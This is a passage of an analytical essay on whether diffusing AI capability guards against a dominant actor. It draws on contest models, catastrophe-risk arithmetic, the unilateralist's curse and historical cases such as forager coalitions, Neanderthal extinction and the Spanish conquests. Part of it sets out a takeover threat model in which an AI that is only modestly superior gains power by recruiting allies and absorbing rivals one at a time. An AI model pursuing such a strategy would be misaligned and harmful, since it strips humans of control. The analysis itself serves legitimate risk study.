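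Combining is difficult even for people who share an interest in stopping the leader. Each ally would like the others to do the fighting, and the allies may have to fight each other over the prize afterwards. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) studied this in experimental three-player contests. Players who chose to form an alliance avoided free-riding better than players whom the experimenters forced into one. But the players willing to make the most effort tended to stay out of alliances. When the experimenters forced them to join, they made even more effort and their partners made less.

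People who download the same open-weight model don't automatically form an alliance. They have no common command, and their hardware is scattered. A state can pool resources by taxing people and giving orders, and a company can do it by hiring. If the nine rivals unite, whoever commands them controls a force of 9, which is much more dangerous than the original leader's force of 2. Buterin's worry about protectors who stay in charge also applies to an alliance against an AI leader.

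Keeping rivals close together can also tempt them to cut corners on safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically valuable work. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model. If there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, even a slight lead decides who wins. The temptation is greatest when the two states are almost level, because cutting corners could then decide the winner.

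This is a problem for people who want diffusion to keep every lead small. But Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage, and diffusion could reduce that advantage. A state has less to fear from losing if it will soon have the winner's technology anyway. Pausing is also rational for both states if they think a loss of control would be bad enough. The model has only two players, so it applies better to governments than to thousands of small groups that lack the resources to race.

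### What cheaper computing does to a lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) examines what happens to a lead as AI gets cheaper to train. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computing per dollar and better algorithms needed less computing to reach the same result.

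Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher capability for the same money, so the largest investors are usually the first to reach new ones. For example, a company might have to spend $1 billion to train a model that can find serious software flaws unaided. If the cost falls to $100 million, a rival with that budget can train one too. But the company's $1 billion now buys ten times as much effective computing as before, and might produce a model with an ability nobody else has.

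How much the remaining lead matters depends on the task. It matters less when performance reaches a ceiling, which brings the strengths in the contest formula closer together. By the early 2000s, for example, programs could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, so spending more gained little and latecomers could catch up. The lead matters more when rivals compete for a fixed prize, as in a court case or the financial trading that Drago and Laine mention, because a fixed prize makes the contest in the formula more decisive.

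Pilz and colleagues note that even with a ceiling, the leaders can still run more copies of a model, and customers who have built their work around a leader's products may find it hard to leave. When a new ability appears suddenly, its first developer may also have a monopoly on it until training costs fall further.

The basic version of their model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap. Open-weight releases narrow it by giving people a capability they could never have afforded to develop, but developers choose which models to release.

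Pilz and colleagues suggest that those with the most advanced models could use them to protect everybody else, for example by detecting cyberattacks. This could work well against individuals with older models, but less well against a rich state close to the frontier. It would also make the public's safety depend on the companies or governments that diffusion is supposed to keep in check.

### Many holders and a small risk each

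Some harms don't require anyone to win a contest. If one person could start a pandemic, the number of people able to do so might matter more than the balance of power between them. Suppose each of *n* holders of a dangerous capability has the same yearly chance *q* of using it to cause a catastrophe, and that their actions are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then

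1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is one in a million, a thousand holders create a yearly risk of 0.1%, and a million holders create a yearly risk of 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts cuts the yearly risk from a million holders to about 1%, which still adds up to almost 10% over a decade. If the number of holders then grows to a hundred million, the yearly risk returns to 63%.

The figure of one in a million makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured the real one. A holder is someone with everything needed to cause the catastrophe, including the skill, materials and time. There are fewer such people than downloads of a model, perhaps far fewer. But their number grows if AI systems begin to supply the missing skills, even if the number of downloads stays the same.

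The assumption that holders are independent is also doubtful. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody can cause a catastrophe, but in the other year someone publishes a working recipe and each of a million holders has a one-in-10,000 chance of using it. Each person's average yearly risk is still one in a million. The chance that anyone makes an attempt in a given year is about 1%, compared with 63% if holders are independent, but the bad year brings about a hundred attempts. A defence designed for one attack at a time might be useless in that year.

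A defence's failures can also be correlated. A defence that stops 99% of attempts might give every attempt a 1% chance of success, whatever the method, or it might block all the usual methods but miss an unusual one. In the second case, attackers could switch to the method that worked, and the success rate would rise quickly. A defence's record against attackers who didn't adapt is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do against attackers who do.

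The average risk per person can also change as access spreads. If a developer vets the first thousand users, the next million will probably be riskier. If criminals steal the model early, later users may be safer on average, because many of the people most eager to misuse it already have it. Holders may also watch and report one another. Since a release may change *q*, *n* and the quality of defence, the calculation is best used to ask how all three change together.

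### The unilateralist's curse and the vulnerable world

A disaster can happen even if no one means harm. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In their example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

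Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release it has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If only one developer has such a model, the chance of a release is 5%. With ten developers it is about 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, whether the model is released depends on the judgment of the most optimistic one.

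Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement, for instance by acting only if a majority would. Sharing evidence could also help, though developers who rely on the same evidence may all make the same mistake. Giving every member a veto would create the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member could block a release that would do a lot of good.

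The access effect makes the curse worse over time, because falling costs give more developers the power to decide. This matters for loss of control as well as misuse. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if leading developers correctly judge a type of model uncontrollable and avoid using it, cheaper training will let more people build one, and eventually one of them may think the leaders were too cautious.

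Bostrom later proposed a more general idea, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Governments could not have relied on the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium to prevent attacks, and a few people willing to destroy a city could have done so.

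Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop people before they act, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom considered much stronger policing and global governance as possible remedies but acknowledged that both carry serious dangers. He left open whether the hypothesis is true.

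A black ball could be dangerous even with few holders. In another of Bostrom's cases, a weapon gives an overwhelming advantage to whichever state strikes first. Restricting that weapon to two governments would leave the main danger in place, because each would fear that the other might strike first. Restricting access helps most when the danger comes from the number of people who could act, and much less when it comes from the incentives of a few.

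### Whether more investment favours attack or defence

When both sides get better tools, the effect on safety depends on what they are attacking and defending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, which they called offence–defence scaling. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

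Suppose a software program has 20 hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal skill. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has an 18% chance of getting at least one usable flaw. If better AI raises each side's chance of finding a given flaw to 50%, the attacker is almost certain to get a usable one. If it raises that chance to 99%, the attacker's chance of getting a usable flaw drops back to 18%, because the defender has also found nearly all the flaws.

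This example assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only 80% of them, the attacker's chance of success at the highest level of investment is about 99% instead of 18%. Equal access to the search tool would then do little for the defender, who needs faster repairs more than better searches. The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but real programmers keep adding new ones.

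Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, the transition could be dangerous. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute criticises Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, for treating a "balance of power" between AI users as the foundation of safety. Wroe objects that strategists found it hard enough to keep two nuclear powers stable, let alone 8.3 billion people with powerful AI. He also warns of a period of cyberattacks and other harm before any balance emerges. The software example has such a period in the middle, when both sides are good at searching but not thorough.

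Other technologies may never reach the stage at which defence wins. Pilz and colleagues cite Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that military technologies differ greatly and that some, such as missiles, probably favour attack. They suggest biology could be similar, because even with an excellent protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study suggests attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and AI may increase it. Wroe points out that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from the balance-of-power argument.

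Researchers agree less about cybersecurity. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models favour attackers, despite the common argument that wide access lets more researchers look for vulnerabilities. It also says that pre-release tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety. Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning suggests that both sides could be right at different times, because open models may help attackers only until defenders can find and repair almost every flaw.

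### The case for a monopoly and the danger of one

If some weapons are cheap, devastating and almost impossible to defend against, the only protection may be to stop most people from getting them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on an internet forum, uses this premise to argue for concentrated power. Training costs fall over time, so more actors will be able to build AI that can design such weapons. Deterrence works between a few states but fails as more actors are involved, because some will be irrational or willing to die. Someone therefore has to prevent the others from building unrestricted systems, and needs a large strategic advantage to do it.

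The essay predicts that the United States and China will take this role. The public could still use AI for medicine and other work, but only after a central authority had removed the dangerous abilities. The essay argues that Buterin's programme of defensive technology wouldn't be enough, because defenders must prepare for every possible weapon while an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker could also release two pandemics at once to overwhelm defences built for one.

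This argument is strong if such weapons exist and AI makes them easy to obtain, but it doesn't show that either is true. It also assumes that the authority can detect forbidden training and keep its own models from being stolen, and that it can keep doing both as the cost of training falls. Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation because it is brittle in this way.

The essay also argues that most people might live well even under a small group of rulers. Advanced AI could make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could support everyone at little cost. Other rulers who wanted to stop them would hesitate, because the generous ones would also control devastating weapons.

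A commenter replied that rulers have urges both to be generous and to hold power over others, and that the urge for power is often stronger. The commenter argued that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms made it possible for a peasant to kill a knight, and that being economically useful had never been enough, since slaves were useful too. The commenter gave North Korea as an example of the danger, because its government can deter foreign armies with nuclear weapons while its citizens have no means of threatening their government. The commenter concluded that it would be good for many people to have cheap offensive weapons.

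The commenter is right that a monopolist is itself a threat and that unenforceable promises of generosity are worth little. But the proposed remedy works only for weapons that people can aim. A rifle can be pointed at a particular ruler or soldier, while an engineered virus threatens everyone, including the people its owner wants to protect. Giving such a virus to a million people would add little to their bargaining power and would bring back the many-holders problem in its worst form.

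The risk from a monopolist also accumulates. If a single authority has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove, the chance that it becomes one within 50 years is almost 40%. That is the same as the risk of catastrophe from a million holders when defences stop 99% of their attempts. When the two risks are equally likely, which is worse depends on how bad and how permanent each outcome would be, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

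Wroe argues for regulation by accountable, elected governments as an alternative to both unrestricted access and authoritarian control. That would concentrate the power to block dangerous uses but give more people a say in how the government uses that power. It reduces the danger of a monopolist only if courts, voters or other states can still resist a government that has the best AI. Under the contest formula, their odds are poor if they have to resist separately and the contest is highly decisive.

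## Evidence from hunter-gatherers and Neanderthals

Under the contest formula, weak rivals have good odds against a strong one only if they can combine or if decisiveness is low. Nomadic hunter-gatherers, who typically live in bands of a few dozen people, could often combine. They are the best early case for spreading capability widely, because many bands had no chief who could give orders, even though some members were much stronger or more skilful than others.

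### Cheap weapons and coalitions

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who lived among the Hadza of Tanzania, argued in 1982 that their hunting weapons made it dangerous to become too rich or too powerful. Hadza men hunt antelope with bows and arrows, and they can use the same weapons to kill a bully. Even a weak or cowardly man could shoot someone in secret. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019), an updated version of a 2015 paper, quotes Woodburn's remark that "effective protection against ambush is impossible" when everyone has such weapons.

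Chimpanzees form alliances against dominant males too, but they have no weapons. Gintis and colleagues cite cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him. A spear makes the same attack quick and much less risky for the attackers. In the contest formula, a spear adds roughly the same deadliness to everyone, which shrinks the strongest man's relative lead. Gintis and colleagues argue that leaders then had to persuade people instead of beating them.

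Christopher Boehm, also an anthropologist, thought bands stayed equal because their members worked to keep them that way. In a 1993 survey of 48 small-scale societies, he described a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They usually began with criticism and ridicule. If that failed, they ignored the offender's orders, moved away, removed him as leader or expelled him, and in extreme cases killed him. A summary of Boehm's work from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville gives the maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." On this view, people in equal bands wanted power as much as anyone else does, but they wanted even more to avoid being dominated.

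Bands often asked a close relative of the offender to carry out an execution, which made a revenge killing less likely. Richard Lee, who studied the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded another way to reduce this risk. After a man named /Twi had killed three people, members of the community ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows, and then men and women stabbed his body with spears. Because everyone had taken part, no single person could be blamed for his death.

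A bully faces more danger as he wrongs more armed men, just as a dangerous technology becomes riskier as more people hold it. But armed men also kill people who aren't bullies. Lee counted 22 killings among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955, or about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the rate in the United States today. Woodburn's point was about men, who owned the hunting weapons, so it explains equality among men better than equality between men and women.

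The foragers' equality depended on their lack of wealth as well as their weapons. Woodburn distinguished "immediate-return" societies, whose members eat food within days of getting it, from "delayed-return" societies, whose members own things such as boats, nets, beehives and stored food. Gintis and colleagues argue that once people can accumulate wealth, a would-be ruler can use it to buy allies and pay guards, and his subordinates can no longer easily kill him. Wealth made this possible but not inevitable, since only a few early farming societies became very unequal, and states appeared only after a millennium of settled agriculture.

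This limits what the case can prove about AI. A hunter's bow was close to the best weapon anyone had, and being rich didn't make it much more effective. A data centre is much more like the stored food and boats of a delayed-return society. Open-weight models give everyone the same tool, but some people can also pay for protection against those who use it as a weapon.

### From recent foragers to the deep past

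Boehm later tried to find out whether early humans lived in the same way. He located 339 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers and selected 150 societies that he thought resembled those of the Late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He analysed the records of 50 of these, and later 65. According to Gintis and colleagues, including Boehm, these societies lived in very different environments but all followed the pattern that Woodburn described.

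The agreement is impressive, but it depends partly on which foragers Boehm selected. He left out those who had accumulated wealth, and Gintis and colleagues think wealth brings hierarchy back. The sample is therefore good evidence about how people live when they can't accumulate much. It can't show how many people in the Pleistocene lived that way, and fossils preserve little evidence of behaviour.

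Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that anthropologists have underestimated how often people settled down, formed ranks and cooperated on a large scale long before farming. As Thomson and colleagues summarise the argument, recent foragers may be a misleading guide to earlier ones because they have often been pushed onto poor land and have dealt with farmers for generations. Settled, ranked groups would probably have favoured rich coasts, and Gintis and colleagues concede that most of the likely sites are now under the sea.

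*The Evolution of Equality* (McCall, 2024) distinguishes weak and strong egalitarianism. In the weak form, there is no real political hierarchy and people differ little in wealth or rank. In the strong form, people also enforce sharing, humble anyone who acts superior and maintain wide networks of mutual aid. McCall questions whether the strong form goes back to our early ancestors. If it doesn't, some early bands may have been equal simply because there was little to fight over, and coalitions would explain less of early equality.

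Still, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that in a number of well-documented societies, armed people who knew each other kept would-be rulers in check, though nobody knows how common this was.

This check also worked only within the band. Gintis and colleagues report that foragers everywhere try to settle quarrels within the band, but their efforts to manage hostility between bands are "sporadic and unpredictable". The same hunting weapons make neighbouring bands very dangerous to one another. In one Nubian cemetery from 12,000 to 14,000 years ago, 40% of the skeletons have weapon injuries. Anthropologists still argue fiercely about how common war was before farming, but many foragers' long-distance trade networks show that it was not constant.

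The two situations differed in people's relationships, not their weapons. Members of a band could gossip about an offender, agree on what he had done and act together, and they would have to go on living with the result. Strangers from two bands could do little of this. Companies and states competing over AI are more like neighbouring bands than members of one band, so giving them all similar capability would not by itself reproduce the restraint seen within a band.

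### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

A popular argument for the other side is that modern humans were cleverer than the Neanderthals and so replaced them. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. Modern humans reached Europe about 45,000 years ago, according to Stanford News (2016), and the Neanderthals were gone within about 5,000 years. If a difference in intelligence caused this, a lead in capability can be fatal to the less capable group even when nobody plans a conquest.

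Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, worked out how such a lead could operate. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for two species that compete for food. For the first species,

d*N*₁/d*t* = *rN*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *bN*₂)/*K*₁)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the two populations, *r* is the growth rate and *K*₁ is the number of people the land could feed if the first species had it to itself. The overlap *b* runs from 0 (no foods in common) to 1 (identical diets). The second species has a matching equation. If *b* is the same for both, the first species drives out the second once *K*₁ is more than 1/*b* times *K*₂. A small advantage is therefore enough only when the diets are very similar. At *b* = 0.9 the first species needs an advantage of about 11%, but at *b* = 0.5 it has to be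 able to feed twice as many people from the same land.

Gilpin and colleagues added culture to these equations. In their version, a group with better skills can feed more people from the same land, and a larger group develops and keeps more skills. This feedback can let a small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture displace a larger Neanderthal population, even if both species are equally good at learning, so the advantage need not be innate. However, Neanderthals could have copied their neighbours, which would have weakened the feedback. The researchers also assumed a cultural advantage, so their result shows that such an advantage would have been enough, but is not evidence that modern humans had one.

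Marcus Feldman, one of the three, soon helped to show that modern humans needed no advantage to replace Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one band, and made neither species better at anything. Occasionally a band dies out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band, of either species, takes its place. Bands of modern humans also arrive from Africa from time to time.

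The Neanderthals still disappear, because more modern humans will come to Europe if those already there die out, while no Neanderthals are left elsewhere to return. With 100 territories, the descendants of a newly settled band have about a 1% chance of eventually taking over all of them. If we treat settlements as independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 settlements and over 99% after 500. Kolodny and Feldman also allowed Neanderthals to migrate into Africa. When Africa had ten times Europe's population and equal numbers of bands moved each way, the Neanderthals won only about one time in ten.

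The main question about this model is whether chance could have replaced the Neanderthals fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman compared it with an overlap between the species of about 12,000 years across Europe and the Levant. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model fits if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years, a rate they considered extremely slow. Climate scientists at the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea reached the opposite conclusion from a simulation. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, they found that only competition, and not abrupt climate shifts or interbreeding, could account for such a rapid disappearance. The shorter the overlap was, the harder the disappearance is to explain by chance alone.

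In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues went further and left modern humans out altogether. They used software that conservationists use to judge whether an endangered species will survive, and gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. They looked at three problems of small populations: inbreeding, bad luck in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties of finding mates and helpers when few people are around.

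Inbreeding alone endangered only groups of about 50, but Allee effects mattered far more. When Allee effects lengthened the average gap between a woman's births from three years to four, a simulated population of 1,000 died out in all ten 10,000-year runs. Some recent foragers have gaps longer than four years. But nobody has measured how strong Allee effects were among Neanderthals, and the model needs an explanation for why a population that had been small for hundreds of thousands of years died out just when modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from each other, which would have hastened their extinction without any competition for food.

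We can't tell from these models whether modern humans were in fact cleverer or better equipped. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence behind eleven proposed explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, most of them based on modern humans having better language, weapons, hunting, diet or social networks. Earlier studies had often compared Neanderthals unfairly with modern humans who lived thousands of years later and had more advanced technology. Villa and Roebroeks compared them with modern humans of the same period, from 200,000 to 40,000 years ago.

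Villa and Roebroeks found no adequate support for any of the eleven hypotheses. Neanderthals hunted large animals, ate fish, birds and plants, made pitch for glue, used pigments and wore eagle claws as ornaments. Villa and Roebroeks accept that modern humans may have brought bows or spear-throwers from Africa, but they found no solid evidence of it. Their review covers only things that leave traces in the ground, so it would miss a more flexible language or a habit of visiting distant relatives, either of which could have mattered a great deal.

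Research since then has mostly strengthened the case against a large gap. In 2025 Hutson and colleagues redated the wooden throwing spears from Schöningen in Germany to about 200,000 years ago, which makes Neanderthals their likely makers. That year Kindler and colleagues also reported that Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord, another German site, had smashed the bones of at least 172 large animals about 125,000 years ago, apparently to boil out the fat, which takes planning and probably storage.

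Isolation now looks like a more important factor in the Neanderthals' decline than it used to. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) examines why their numbers fell although the area of suitable land did not. One possibility it raises is that the population had split into groups that could not reach better land or exchange members. In 2024, Slimak and colleagues had reported genetic evidence that Thorin, a late Neanderthal from southern France, belonged to a lineage that had been isolated from other Neanderthals for some 50,000 years, even though some of them lived fairly close by.

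Specialists lean the same way. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a 2020 survey in which 216 researchers rated possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest by a wide margin, at 4.44, compared with 3.19 for modern humans' social advantages, 2.60 for their technological advantages and 2.19 for their cognitive advantages. The respondents disagreed widely about competition, so the survey doesn't rule it out. Fewer than a third of the researchers who were emailed replied.

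The Neanderthals are therefore a poor example of intelligence beating numbers, but they don't support the case for diffusion either. It seems that a population living in small, isolated groups can be entirely replaced by neighbours who are no cleverer, if those neighbours keep arriving from a much larger population. Giving each group better tools would not have removed that disadvantage.

### Whether humans rule other animals by intelligence

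People who fear advanced AI often use a simpler comparison. They argue that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to us.

The writer David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that culture, rather than raw intelligence, made humans powerful. He says humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years without being noticeably more powerful than chimpanzees. Their power began to grow quickly only in the last few thousand years, as they accumulated technology, and the industrial revolution almost certainly didn't happen because people were suddenly born cleverer.

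Chapman is right about the industrial revolution but exaggerates how weak earlier humans were. Gintis and colleagues describe evidence that groups with primitive weapons drove big predators off their kills long before our species existed. Before anyone farmed, people with fire, spears and sewn clothes had also spread across most of the world, which chimpanzees never came close to doing.

The objection also doesn't explain why chimpanzees, which have had just as long to accumulate technology, still crack nuts with stones. Humans must have some inherited ability to learn from each other and build on the results, even if the benefits took a very long time to appear. Intelligence in this sense was necessary but not sufficient for human power.

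So we can learn little from the comparison with chimpanzees about contests between human groups, which all have that ability. The comparison is more relevant to loss of control, but the long delay may not be reassuring. Humans had to invent writing, metalworking and science before they could use them. An AI system trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated and may need little time to act on it.

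### Knowledge spread across many minds

If culture explains human power, the size of the group that shares it should matter. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by counting the types of tools that ten societies in Oceania used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship was weaker between these extremes. Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22 types, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had only 19.

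The number of tool types grew more slowly than population. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many types of tool. Kline and Boyd concluded that two populations with the same mental abilities can leave very different tools behind if one is larger or better connected, and this bears on the Neanderthals too.

A comparison of ten island societies can't separate the effect of population size from everything else that varies between islands, so Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013. They put players into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game. The players then chose which to make and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had been taught, improved on it more often and were more likely to retain both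 skills. The game was short and the experimenters supplied the designs, but they were able to control group size.

Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues criticised the wider theory in 2016. They argued that the best-known mathematical models link population size to complex technology only under implausible conditions, for instance if learners can reliably identify and copy the most skilled person. They also pointed out that studies of farming peoples, such as Kline and Boyd's islanders, tend to find the link, but studies of hunter-gatherers mostly don't. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of going hungry seems to predict the complexity of their tools better than population size does. Neanderthals were hunter-gatherers too, so this weakens the case for explaining their fate by the size of their pool of ideas. The experiment is still evidence that larger groups can help when people do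 learn from each other.

Even in this limited form, the theory gives advocates of open AI a good argument. If progress depends on many people seeing and improving each other's work, a company that keeps its methods secret slows everybody down, possibly including itself. Konwinski's research commons relies on this idea. But more contact isn't always better. In a later experiment, Derex and Boyd found that groups whose members were only partly connected produced more complex inventions than groups in which everyone could see everything, because the fully connected players settled too soon on the same approach. A million people who consult the same AI model may also settle too soon on the same approach.

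But the theory also implies that power belongs to the network rather than to the person who holds the tool. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone inherits a great deal of knowledge but can add to it only through their own efforts, rather like the inhabitants of a small island. A company that runs thousands of copies of its best model, and trains the next one on what they all learn, is more like Hawaii, with its large population. Independent users could form a large group by publishing what they discover, but the company could then read it too.

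## Conquests by small forces with better knowledge and weapons

The conquests that worry writers on AI were fast and deliberate, unlike modern humans' replacement of the Neanderthals, which took thousands of years and was probably unintended. Within about 30 years in the early sixteenth century, small parties of Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and about a thousand Portuguese soldiers seized some of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean.

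The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, drew a warning from these events in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Small forces have sometimes taken control of societies thousands of times their size.
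2. They had better weapons than their opponents and more experience of conquest, but neither advantage was overwhelming.
3. So a modest advantage can be enough, because the newcomers can win over local people and use their strength in the next fight.
4. An AI system, or a small group that takes advice from one, could have an advantage at least that large.
5. It could therefore take over from a small base, without any miraculous new technology.

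Kokotajlo wrote that an AI system that was better, "but not that much better", than the rest might still take over, even in a world full of weaker AI systems under human control. If he is right, spreading AI capability offers much less protection than its advocates hope.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) uses the same three conquests, along with the British settlement of Australia and many other cases. It argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage over people than the Spaniards had over the Aztecs. Miller, who wrote the essay with a lot of help from AI, set out to collect cases that ended badly, so the essay doesn't show how often small forces win.

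Kokotajlo's inference fails if something other than weapons and experience did most of the work, so the details of each conquest matter.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he crossed Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him in September and then joined him. According to *Native conquistadors* (2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, they contributed tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the country and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe place to retreat to.

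The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for siding with Cortés. The Aztecs were old enemies, and Cortés wrote that he had burnt more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before their leaders asked for peace. Carballo adds that a victorious city-state in the region normally collected tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans therefore had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

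In November Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people joined to the shore by narrow causeways. By his own account he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage within about a week and ruled through him for over five months. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), because Cortés needed a legal excuse for an illegal expedition and other Spaniards' memoirs describe a prisoner who went on ordering human sacrifices against their wishes. Townsend thinks Cortés was a guest until April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest him and he seized Moctezuma in desperation.

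Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and recruited them. He returned to a city in revolt, and at the end of June the Spaniards fled along the causeways at night. Between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The Spaniards lost despite their guns, horses, steel and captive emperor, when they had relatively few allies at hand.

The Spaniards did much better in open country. After they regrouped, they fought many battles over several weeks before Cortés recorded the first Spanish death of his new campaign. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, but he could replace their dead leaders with men loyal to him, as Hoffman (2015) points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*

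For the final attack, in May 1521, Cortés had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies. He also had thirteen brigantines, small armed galleys that his men built some fifty miles away, carried to the lake in pieces and reassembled. The brigantines sank Aztec canoes, protected the causeways and cut off the city's food. The allies opened gaps in the causeways so the brigantines could pass. The siege still lasted three months.

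Cortés added his opponents' strength to his own, like the leader in the earlier example who fights nine rivals one at a time. He first added the Tlaxcalans, then the Spaniards who had come to arrest him, and then one town after another around the lake.

### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men and no local allies. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start a civil war between two of his sons, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won. Pizarro invited him to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, ambushed him and routed a bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 men. Hoffman reports that Pizarro then collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and executed Atahualpa anyway in 1533.

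Pizarro won at Cajamarca by ambush, so the victory doesn't prove what steel and horses could do in battle, although people often cite it as proof. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, which records what Kokotajlo learnt from further reading, notes that Atahualpa's men came to the meeting unarmed. Under Lanchester's square law, each of Pizarro's men would have had to be about 900 times as effective as an opponent just to match 5,000 of them in battle, and no sword or horse makes a soldier that effective.

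Knowledge gained from earlier conquests mattered more in Peru than in Mexico. Pizarro had spoken to Cortés beforehand, and more than half of his men had probably fought Native Americans before. The Incas had heard nothing about what happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past all their defences to meet the emperor. After the Spanish captured the emperor, the Incas kept obeying his orders, even though he was speaking for his captors.

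The rebellion of 1536 is a fairer test of Spanish fighting strength, because by then the Incas knew whom they were dealing with. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. His army of over 100,000 besieged Cuzco for a year but failed to take it from 190 Spaniards and their native allies. Even with those allies, the defence was remarkable. Spain did not control the whole region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the Inca leadership in an afternoon.

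### The Indian Ocean, 1506–1513

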